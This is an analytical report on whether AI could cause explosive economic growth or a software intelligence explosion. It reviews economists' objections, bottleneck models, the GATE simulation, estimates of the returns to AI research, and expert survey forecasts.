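Several economists reviewed drafts of the report. Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy trading with it did not. Benjamin Jones, who has also written about AI and growth, considered growth of 30% very unlikely.

Jones doubted that history offers any precedent for explosive growth. Growth rose tenfold if it started at 0.3% a year, but a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, so the ratio depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. The rise in percentage points, only about three, is much more certain. Davidson accepted part of this criticism, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%.

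They also disagreed about what people would buy. At 30% a year, income per person rises about 700-fold in 25 years. Davidson pointed out that some people already consume $1 million in goods and services a year, about a hundred times the world average. Growth of 30% a year would bring everyone to that level in 18 years, without any new products. Jones answered that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would fix those.

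Jones's main objection was that an economy's growth is limited by the things it does badly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet this hardly matters for national output because corn has become cheap. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but having more of them would not make trips across town faster. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

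Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold increase. The difference comes from how well the two halves can substitute for each other. Davidson used an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, and in the same formula Jones's answer corresponds to about 0.37. By the end of their exchange, Jones thought that a single decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a longer period of it.

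### How a bottleneck limits output

A simple example shows where these numbers come from. Suppose that AI can do tasks with 90% of the weight in the economy, that people must do the other 10%, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5. With X as the amount of automated work and H as the amount of human work, both starting at 1, output is

Y = 1/(0.9/X + 0.1/H)

If X grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output approaches 10·H. Unlimited gains in nine-tenths of the economy therefore raise output at most tenfold.

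| Increase in automated work | Output | Share of spending that goes to human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

The last column shows Baumol's cost disease, the same shift in spending that shrank farming's share of output. As a result, further automation adds less and less to output.

The ceiling is higher if the displaced workers can move. If nine-tenths of the workforce joins the remaining tenth in the human tasks, H also rises tenfold and output can rise 100-fold. This assumes the retrained workers are as good at these tasks as the people already doing them, so the true ceiling is probably somewhere between the two. Both ceilings also depend heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of one-third, output can rise 3.2-fold if workers can't move and 32-fold if they can. At two-thirds,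 the ceilings are 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. This is the best evidence they have, but it concerns how firms have combined machines and workers in the past. It does not directly measure how well people could do without legal advice or surgery if they had unlimited amounts of everything else.

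A bottleneck that caps output can rule out lasting explosive growth but still allow a burst, because it limits how much output can grow, but not how fast. A tenfold rise over nine years is explosive growth, while the same rise over thirty years is growth of 8% a year.

### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy with many essential tasks, in which both production and research gradually become automated. In their model, Baumol's cost disease explains why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. Full automation can lead to a singularity. Without full automation, the tasks that are essential and hard to improve determine the growth rate.

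Continuing automation can still keep growth high. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI can do an unlimited amount of each task it takes over, and displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. Output is then inversely proportional to the share of tasks left to people. Growth of 30% a year would require automating 23% of the remaining tasks every year. After ten years, people would still do 7% of the tasks they did at the start.

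Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extended this approach in 2026. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that automation can produce explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in the chain of production. Jones makes a similar argument in another 2026 paper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee prevents a singularity. This may be true, but with an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers, output could still rise 100-fold, enough for almost 18 years of growth at 30%.

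Other recent papers disagree on whether every bottleneck has to disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats the condition that the whole economy must be fully automated. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which advances in one field help research in others, and a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

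Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the speed of automation near the end of the process matters most. Suppose that AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year for a century, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited AI work on each automated task, and workers who move freely. Output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% in the fiftieth and 21% in the ninetieth, and growth first exceeds 30% in the ninety-third. If the last tenth of tasks can't be automated, growth peaks at 21% and then this source of growth stops. Growth is the same in both cases for the first 90 years, so the data from those years wouldn't show which case applies.

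### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far smaller effects. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, he estimated in 2025 that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. TFP normally grows 1.25% a year, so this is at most about six months of extra progress.

Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably affect in that time, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. He then lowers the estimate to below 0.53% because early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Success in harder tasks depends on many details of the situation, and there is often no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Output rises somewhat more than TFP because firms also invest more. *The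 economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 1.25% over the decade as the midpoint of his estimates for output.

This estimate is compatible with the models of full automation, because it assumes that AI will affect only a small part of the economy and make that part slightly cheaper. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. The method is accurate only for small changes, so it can't be used to predict what happens when AI does nearly everything. It is a reasonable warning that useful AI can spread widely without any visible explosion in growth. But the result is small because of the 4.6% figure, which depends on what AI could do when researchers made the underlying estimates.

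### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. Research by AI creates increasing returns, the number of AI workers could grow very fast, and even partial automation could cause a large one-time rise in output. They consider the third reason weaker than the others, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI never supplied more than nine times as much work as people do, output would rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

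They then rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for restrictions to last everywhere | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about 100-fold first | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | A transition of 30–40 years is about the slowest plausible | Unlikely |
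| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | It could still do most tasks | Unlikely |
| Ideas become even harder to find | More AI workers raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official output figures have shown little bias | Unlikely |
| People prefer human work | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
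| Physics limits production | The economy is far below the limits | Very unlikely |

If each of the nine objections had an independent 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very good at solving problems, it would help with most bottlenecks at once, which raises the chance that none of them holds. They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

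Some of the ratings depend on assumptions about speed. For unreliable AI, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of tasks need people and the elasticity is one-third, and say this could well prevent explosive growth. They use the same numbers for people's preference for human work, but say the resulting rise in output, roughly eightfold, would be explosive if it took less than a decade. Both statements can be true, since output growing at 30% a year takes about eight years to rise eightfold. The rating therefore depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI, which the model does not explain.

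### Energy, land and slow investment

The Earth receives about a thousand times as much power from sunlight as people now use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu infer that shortages of energy and land would not stop growth early. However, if the economy grew at 30% a year and used land and energy no more efficiently than now, built-up areas would cover all habitable land after 16 years, and energy use would equal all incoming sunlight after 26. Explosive growth could therefore continue for one or two decades within these limits, but not for a century.

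Physical construction could be a tighter constraint, because output can't grow by 30% a year for long unless power stations, factories and robots multiply almost as fast. The best precedent is China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for decades and by 15% in its best years, so 30% would be two to three times as fast. China managed this with human workers, so AI workers helping with construction could allow faster growth, though China was copying equipment that already existed elsewhere.

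Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between spending money and getting a working machine reduce growth only slightly. The reduction can be enough to matter at the threshold. If growth would be g₀ without delays, and investment takes T years on average to become productive, the actual rate g satisfies

g·(1 + g·T) = g₀

With g₀ at 30% and an average delay of two years, growth is about 21%. Firms also have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on new methods and skills that the statistics do not count as investment, and measured gains come only later.

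### Regulation

Governments could limit large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so that developers can't use much of their data. Large data centres are easy to find, so such rules could work for a time. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt the rules would last for decades, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make training affordable for more people, and countries that held back would lose wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. Davidson adds that a single country without restrictions might be enough for explosive growth to occur.

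Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and plans anyway. This shows that it is hard to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about laws that protect a country's own workers, which were Benjamin Jones's concern. Doctors, lawyers and unionised civil servants would have strong reasons to keep some of their work for humans, and a few rules that did so could create the bottlenecks that limit growth.

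### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI tried to combine these mechanisms in a single simulation, described in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts. In the first, spending on chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, more effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each. In the third, AI, people and capital produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

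Users of the simulation choose inputs such as the elasticity between tasks, the returns to AI research, the cost of expanding production quickly, and the amount of compute needed to automate everything. The model then calculates how output, consumption, investment and automation change over time.

With the default settings in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth surges well before AI can do every task. It exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI has automated roughly 50–70%. At the default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.61, unlimited AI work on 30% of tasks can raise output about 2.5-fold if displaced workers move to other tasks. That equals about five years of growth at 20%, so the surge continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

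Potlogea and Ho's default simulation gives growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers do not move to other work. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

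The result depends on enormous investment. *GATE* assumes a planner who chooses all spending to maximise people's consumption over time. With the default settings, this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was for $500 billion. The planner invests so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI earn much of that. When the model also accounts for investors' doubts and for research value that goes to others, spending falls only to about 15% of world output.

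Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between the model and real investment. They think it is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know of obstacles the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Either way, the simulation's early dates depend on spending that never happened, so they are not useful as forecasts.

Some of *GATE*'s other omissions make its predicted growth too fast, and others make it too slow. The model leaves out shortages of training data, and its list of tasks never changes, although new kinds of work have appeared throughout the history of automation. Potlogea and Ho add that it leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through the economy. It also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which makes its predicted growth too slow, since a large AI workforce would presumably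 invent other things. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should not be nearly certain either that AI will cause explosive growth or that it won't.

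## Models in which AI research speeds itself up

An economy of AI workers has to build power stations, factories and robots before its output can grow explosively. AI research needs much less construction, because developers can use an improved program to develop the next one almost immediately, on chips they already own. Many forecasters therefore expect progress to accelerate first in AI software. They model a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and they call a large acceleration driven by this loop a software intelligence explosion.

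Most of these models start from the idea production function, where A now stands for the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research labour grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β because further ideas are harder to find. As before, progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

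### Working out a date

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into this equation. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

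The first doubling in the model is set at 4.5 months, because better software has recently been halving the computing power needed to train a given AI model about that often. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The curve becomes infinite at t* = 1/(b·g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. A doubling time of 4.5 months gives a growth rate of 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 a month, and b is 0.39, so t* is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. This is also about 17 months, but only by coincidence. This calculation uses 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial speed, but growth accelerates from the first day, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the curve becomes infinite after 19 months, less than two months after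 progress reaches ten times its initial speed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also studies improvements that arrive at random, gives both dates.

Neither date is a forecast, because the months count from the day AI does all AI research, which has not come yet. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. It also keeps r constant, although Chan and colleagues say r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. On the other hand, the calculation may overestimate the wait, because it sets the initial speed at what human researchers have achieved, and a fully automated laboratory might have far more labour from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

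The λ of 1.40 is another reason for doubt. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would produce 2.6 times as many new ideas, whereas growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The date depends on the separate values of λ and β, and the historical record leaves those more uncertain than r. Every row of the table has an r of 1.39 and the same initial growth rate.

| λ | β | Months until the curve becomes infinite |
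|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 33 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 78 |

The same evidence on returns is thus compatible with both a wait of under 18 months and one of more than six years.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimate how far such an explosion might go before it runs out of improvements. They simulate AI progress from the moment AI can do all AI research, holding computing power fixed.

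The simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time. The first doubling after full automation takes the recent doubling time, three months, divided by an initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 8, that is about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(λ/r − λ) times as long as the one before, which is the rule from the idea production function written in terms of r. The simulation lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

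They run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their λ is only 0.3 because it combines two limits on extra labour. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which gives an exponent of 0.6. That is then multiplied by 0.5, because thinking is only half of what research needs and experiments are the rest.

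The initial speed-up depends on how full automation is defined. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers surveyed about how much this would speed up AI progress gave answers from 2 to 20 times, which implied roughly a tenfold speed-up in software. The same researchers gave higher figures when they estimated each source of speed-up separately, which implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives a 15-fold speed-up. They chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

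The room for improvement is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a person learns over a lifetime with about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the calculations needed by a factor of ten thousand, give or take a factor of a hundred. They think learning could be more efficient still, because a brain sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on matters irrelevant to research, and has to use slow connections that fit inside a skull. Multiplying their guesses for such handicaps gives a further 4 to 14 factors of ten, and they cut the top of that range to 10 in case they counted some gains twice. The largest past improvement they cite is much smaller, a hundredfold gain in three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

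A year of AI progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress do. Within four months, at least three years of progress happen in about 40% of the runs, and at least ten years in about 10%.

The one-year results are close to what the assumed initial speed-up would give if the pace then stayed constant. Three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, and 60% of the runs start at least that fast. Ten years in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast as usual, and 17% of the runs start at least that fast. The feedback loop matters more to the most extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast as usual, and although no run starts at that speed, 12% achieve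 it.

With the median inputs, the feedback loop adds little. The returns start at 1.2 and fall below 1 when software has gone a sixth of the way to its limits, or just under two of the eleven factors of ten between it and those limits. By then progress is less than a third faster than at the start, and afterwards it slows. Even so, an eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would bring four years of AI progress.

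Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. In the first, developers use some of each improvement to shorten training runs, and the results hardly change. In the second, AI takes over research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but this variant also starts with higher returns and more room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would take at most the first digit of each percentage seriously. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less progress and doubt that an explosion would improve software more than tenfold.

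### Evidence on the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. When both grow steadily, r is software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every year and software doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5.

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, chess programs that wrote their own successors would have improved more and more slowly. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson compared growth rates in several areas of software and put r between 1 and 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and Chan and colleagues took their values from these. Karthik Tadepalli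 of the research organisation GovAI compares most of these figures with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, mainly running costs | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
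| Language models, training costs | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, was even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their range for language models was entirely above 1.

Measuring research effort is difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and it can give the wrong r if the number of those people grew at a different rate. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics whose work the companies use.

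Software is no easier to measure. The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, but most estimates of r use the compute needed to train one. When better software reduces the compute needed for training, a developer can train a more capable model with the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises effective research labour in proportion, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

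Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for everything they thought it missed.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design software for | 1.7 |
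| Returns fall before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the others bring it back below its starting value. Each adjustment is plausible, but most rest on rough judgement. If any one of the reductions were slightly larger, the final figure would fall below 1. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is therefore more informative than the median.

The adjustment for larger machines could be much too small. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the amount of computing power used. The rest came from innovations whose benefit grows with computing power, such as the transformer design behind current language models.

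In Tadepalli's calculation, r depends heavily on how software progress is measured. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. His pooled estimate is that software efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year, which makes r 1.07. If he used only the falling cost of running openly available models, which is 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of better chips, r would be 1.36. If he counted only the gains that do not depend on scale, r would be 0.1. The 0.1 figure is probably too low for the future, because developers already have enormous machines and can still invent software suited to them. But past estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they probably overstate the returns when computing power is fixed.

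### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which requires chips. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them might be left waiting for results. Whether this would stop AI research from speeding itself up depends partly on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and experiments at 1, with equal weights, so multiplying labour by 900 multiplies research input by 30. If the elasticity were two-thirds, even unlimited labour would multiply research input only fourfold, and at one-half it would only double it. With their exponent of 0.6 for duplicated work, the largest possible speed-up would be about 2.3 times at an elasticity of two-thirds and 1.5 times at one-half. Both are far below their median estimate of 8 times,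 and 1.5 is below the bottom of their range.

Direct evidence on this elasticity is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help in that case, because it would improve the experiments and the training runs equally.

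Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow. Some innovations work on small models and fail on large ones, which small experiments would not reveal. But developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better theory could let them extrapolate further. AI researchers could also catch more mistakes before a run begins and stop unpromising runs sooner.

Past progress is an argument against the bottleneck. Growth in computing power allowed developers to run many more small experiments, but not more experiments the size of their largest models, because those models grew as well. If the largest experiments mattered most, progress should have suffered already. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce r only modestly. However, the largest experiments each used more computing power than the last, which would not happen with a fixed stock of chips.

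Researchers' own expectations also suggest that computing power is a moderate constraint. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, interviewed AI researchers, who said that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden's equation implies a similar slowdown of 50%. But the interviews concerned human researchers, who have far more computing power per unit of cognitive labour than a laboratory with 900 times the labour would have, so the elasticity at that extreme is mostly guesswork.

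### Before AI can do all the research

The models described so far begin when AI can do every research task, and they count labour in interchangeable units. Tadepalli objects that counting labour this way means that enough weak researchers could match any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

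His own model divides research into tasks and distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Progress can keep accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

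Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above. For capability, he measures how quickly research effort raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research. He uses METR's task horizon, the length of the tasks an AI completes half the time. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

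When he varies all the inputs within the published ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the evidence and the model leaves out experiments. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which it is in 80% of cases. How fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

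Anthropic's figures raise doubts about the high estimate for capability. Chan and colleagues note that the company reported a rise in the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The share left to people fell by a quarter in those five months, whereas Tadepalli's method implies a fall of about two-thirds. At Anthropic's rate, his formula would give capability returns of about 1. The comparison is rough, because five months is a short period and Tadepalli's standard, completing a task half the time, is much lower than completing it with little supervision. But it suggests that capability could be nearly as much of a constraint as efficiency.

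### Explosive growth without a singularity date

In all of these equations, a return above 1 leads to infinity at some finite date unless the modeller adds a limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this owes much to the mathematical form people have chosen. Making the growth of A proportional to a power of A allows only two kinds of acceleration-free growth, slower than exponential and exponential, and anything faster reaches a singularity. Other equations allow more. For example, if

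dA/dt = A·ln A

then A grows as a double exponential, which outpaces every ordinary exponential but has no singularity date. The time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small step, which is the integral of 1/(A·ln A), and that integral has no finite value. An equation like this could arise if the number of AI researchers grew with A and each one became slightly more productive, in proportion to ln A, because of what the others discovered.

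A stronger objection is that each round of improvement takes time. A developer has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next, and differential equations leave out this delay. Suppose that each round adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. The successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows extremely fast, but it is finite after any number of rounds. The solution to the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite by the end of the first round, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

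A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the rounds must shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and continue to halve, they all finish within 24 months. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and still shrink towards zero, but the first thousand take seven and a half years and the total grows without limit. The size of the improvements matters little. Adding one unit to A each round is enough for a singularity if the rounds shrink fast enough, and otherwise no finite improvement per round is enough.

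The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work of improving them. The next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. Real rounds can't shrink like that for long, because training a leading model can take three months or more and manufacturing a new generation of chips takes years. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools it works with, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

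If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length and each one improves AI by the same proportion, growth settles at a constant rate. Ord describes four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect obstacles to bend the growth curve into an S-shape well before any singularity.

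Growth could still be explosive without a singularity. If each round doubled AI software and the rounds shortened from a year to a month, growth would rise from twofold to 4,096-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden's results include a limit on software and don't depend on reaching infinity. Ord's argument weakens any date calculated from the point where a curve becomes infinite, including the 17-month estimate. It also gives a reason to watch how long developers take to build each new system, because a falling doubling time alone does not show that a singularity is approaching.

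Even a genuine singularity, in which A becomes infinite, might reflect only a modest change in what AI can do. Suppose A measures how long an AI works on a set of tasks, on average, before making a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on those tasks, A becomes infinite, but the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. METR's task horizon is somewhat similar. If it were infinite, an AI could complete tasks like METR's at any length, but it might still be poor at other kinds of work.

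### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues, citing this analysis, write that the productivity gains from automated research have not reached the level this would require, though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

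Tadepalli's model suggests why an AI developer could automate much of its research before seeing a large acceleration. If AI could do 26% of research tasks in unlimited amounts and people moved to the remaining tasks, research capacity would rise at most 2.2-fold at his central elasticity of 0.61. The ceiling would be about 10-fold at 60% automation and 370-fold at 90%. As in the models of the whole economy, most of the gain comes at high levels of automation.

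The AI Futures Project expects the later stages to go quickly. In *AI 2027*, an AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligent AI follows within about a year. Davidson and Houlden say the project's method relies less on estimates of r than on judgements about how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. The project then shortens that time to account for AI assistance. For example, work that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made research 20 times as fast.

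This avoids extrapolating r, but it requires estimates of how long it would take to do something nobody has done, and of how much future AI would help. The forecasters estimated that a superhuman programmer would speed up software progress 5-fold and a superhuman AI researcher 417-fold. The 417-fold estimate is 13 times the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, although it is for a more capable AI than theirs. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI Futures Project's median scenario.

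The March 2027 date also depends on when AI becomes good enough to start the process, which a model of the loop can't determine. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in METR's task horizon and tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last several months. They add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

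## What experts, forecasting platforms and markets expect

People can agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree about growth. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has a well-known question on when a single AI system will pass four tests, one of which is assembling a model car from instructions. A system could pass all four while the world economy kept growing at 3%. Anyone who forecasts faster growth must also judge what would happen once such systems exist, and far fewer surveys have asked about that.

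### AI researchers on a tenfold speedup

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers this second question since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the probability that, as a result, the pace of "global technological improvement will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years and within thirty years.

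AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found median answers of 20% for two years and 80% for thirty years in October 2023, the same as in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. Each saw only some of the questions, and 298 answered this one.

Converting these probabilities into calendar dates requires a date for HLMI. The same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A person who held both views would see at least a 40% chance of the speedup by 2077 (half of 80%), and at least a 10% chance by 2049. But AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. The two questions should have similar answers, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Starting from 2116 moves the 40%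 date to 2146. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI dates have received far more publicity than the full-automation dates.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 50% date for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 survey had put HLMI at 2061, and the 2022 survey at 2059. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought their date for HLMI forward by fourteen years but didn't change their views on what would follow it.

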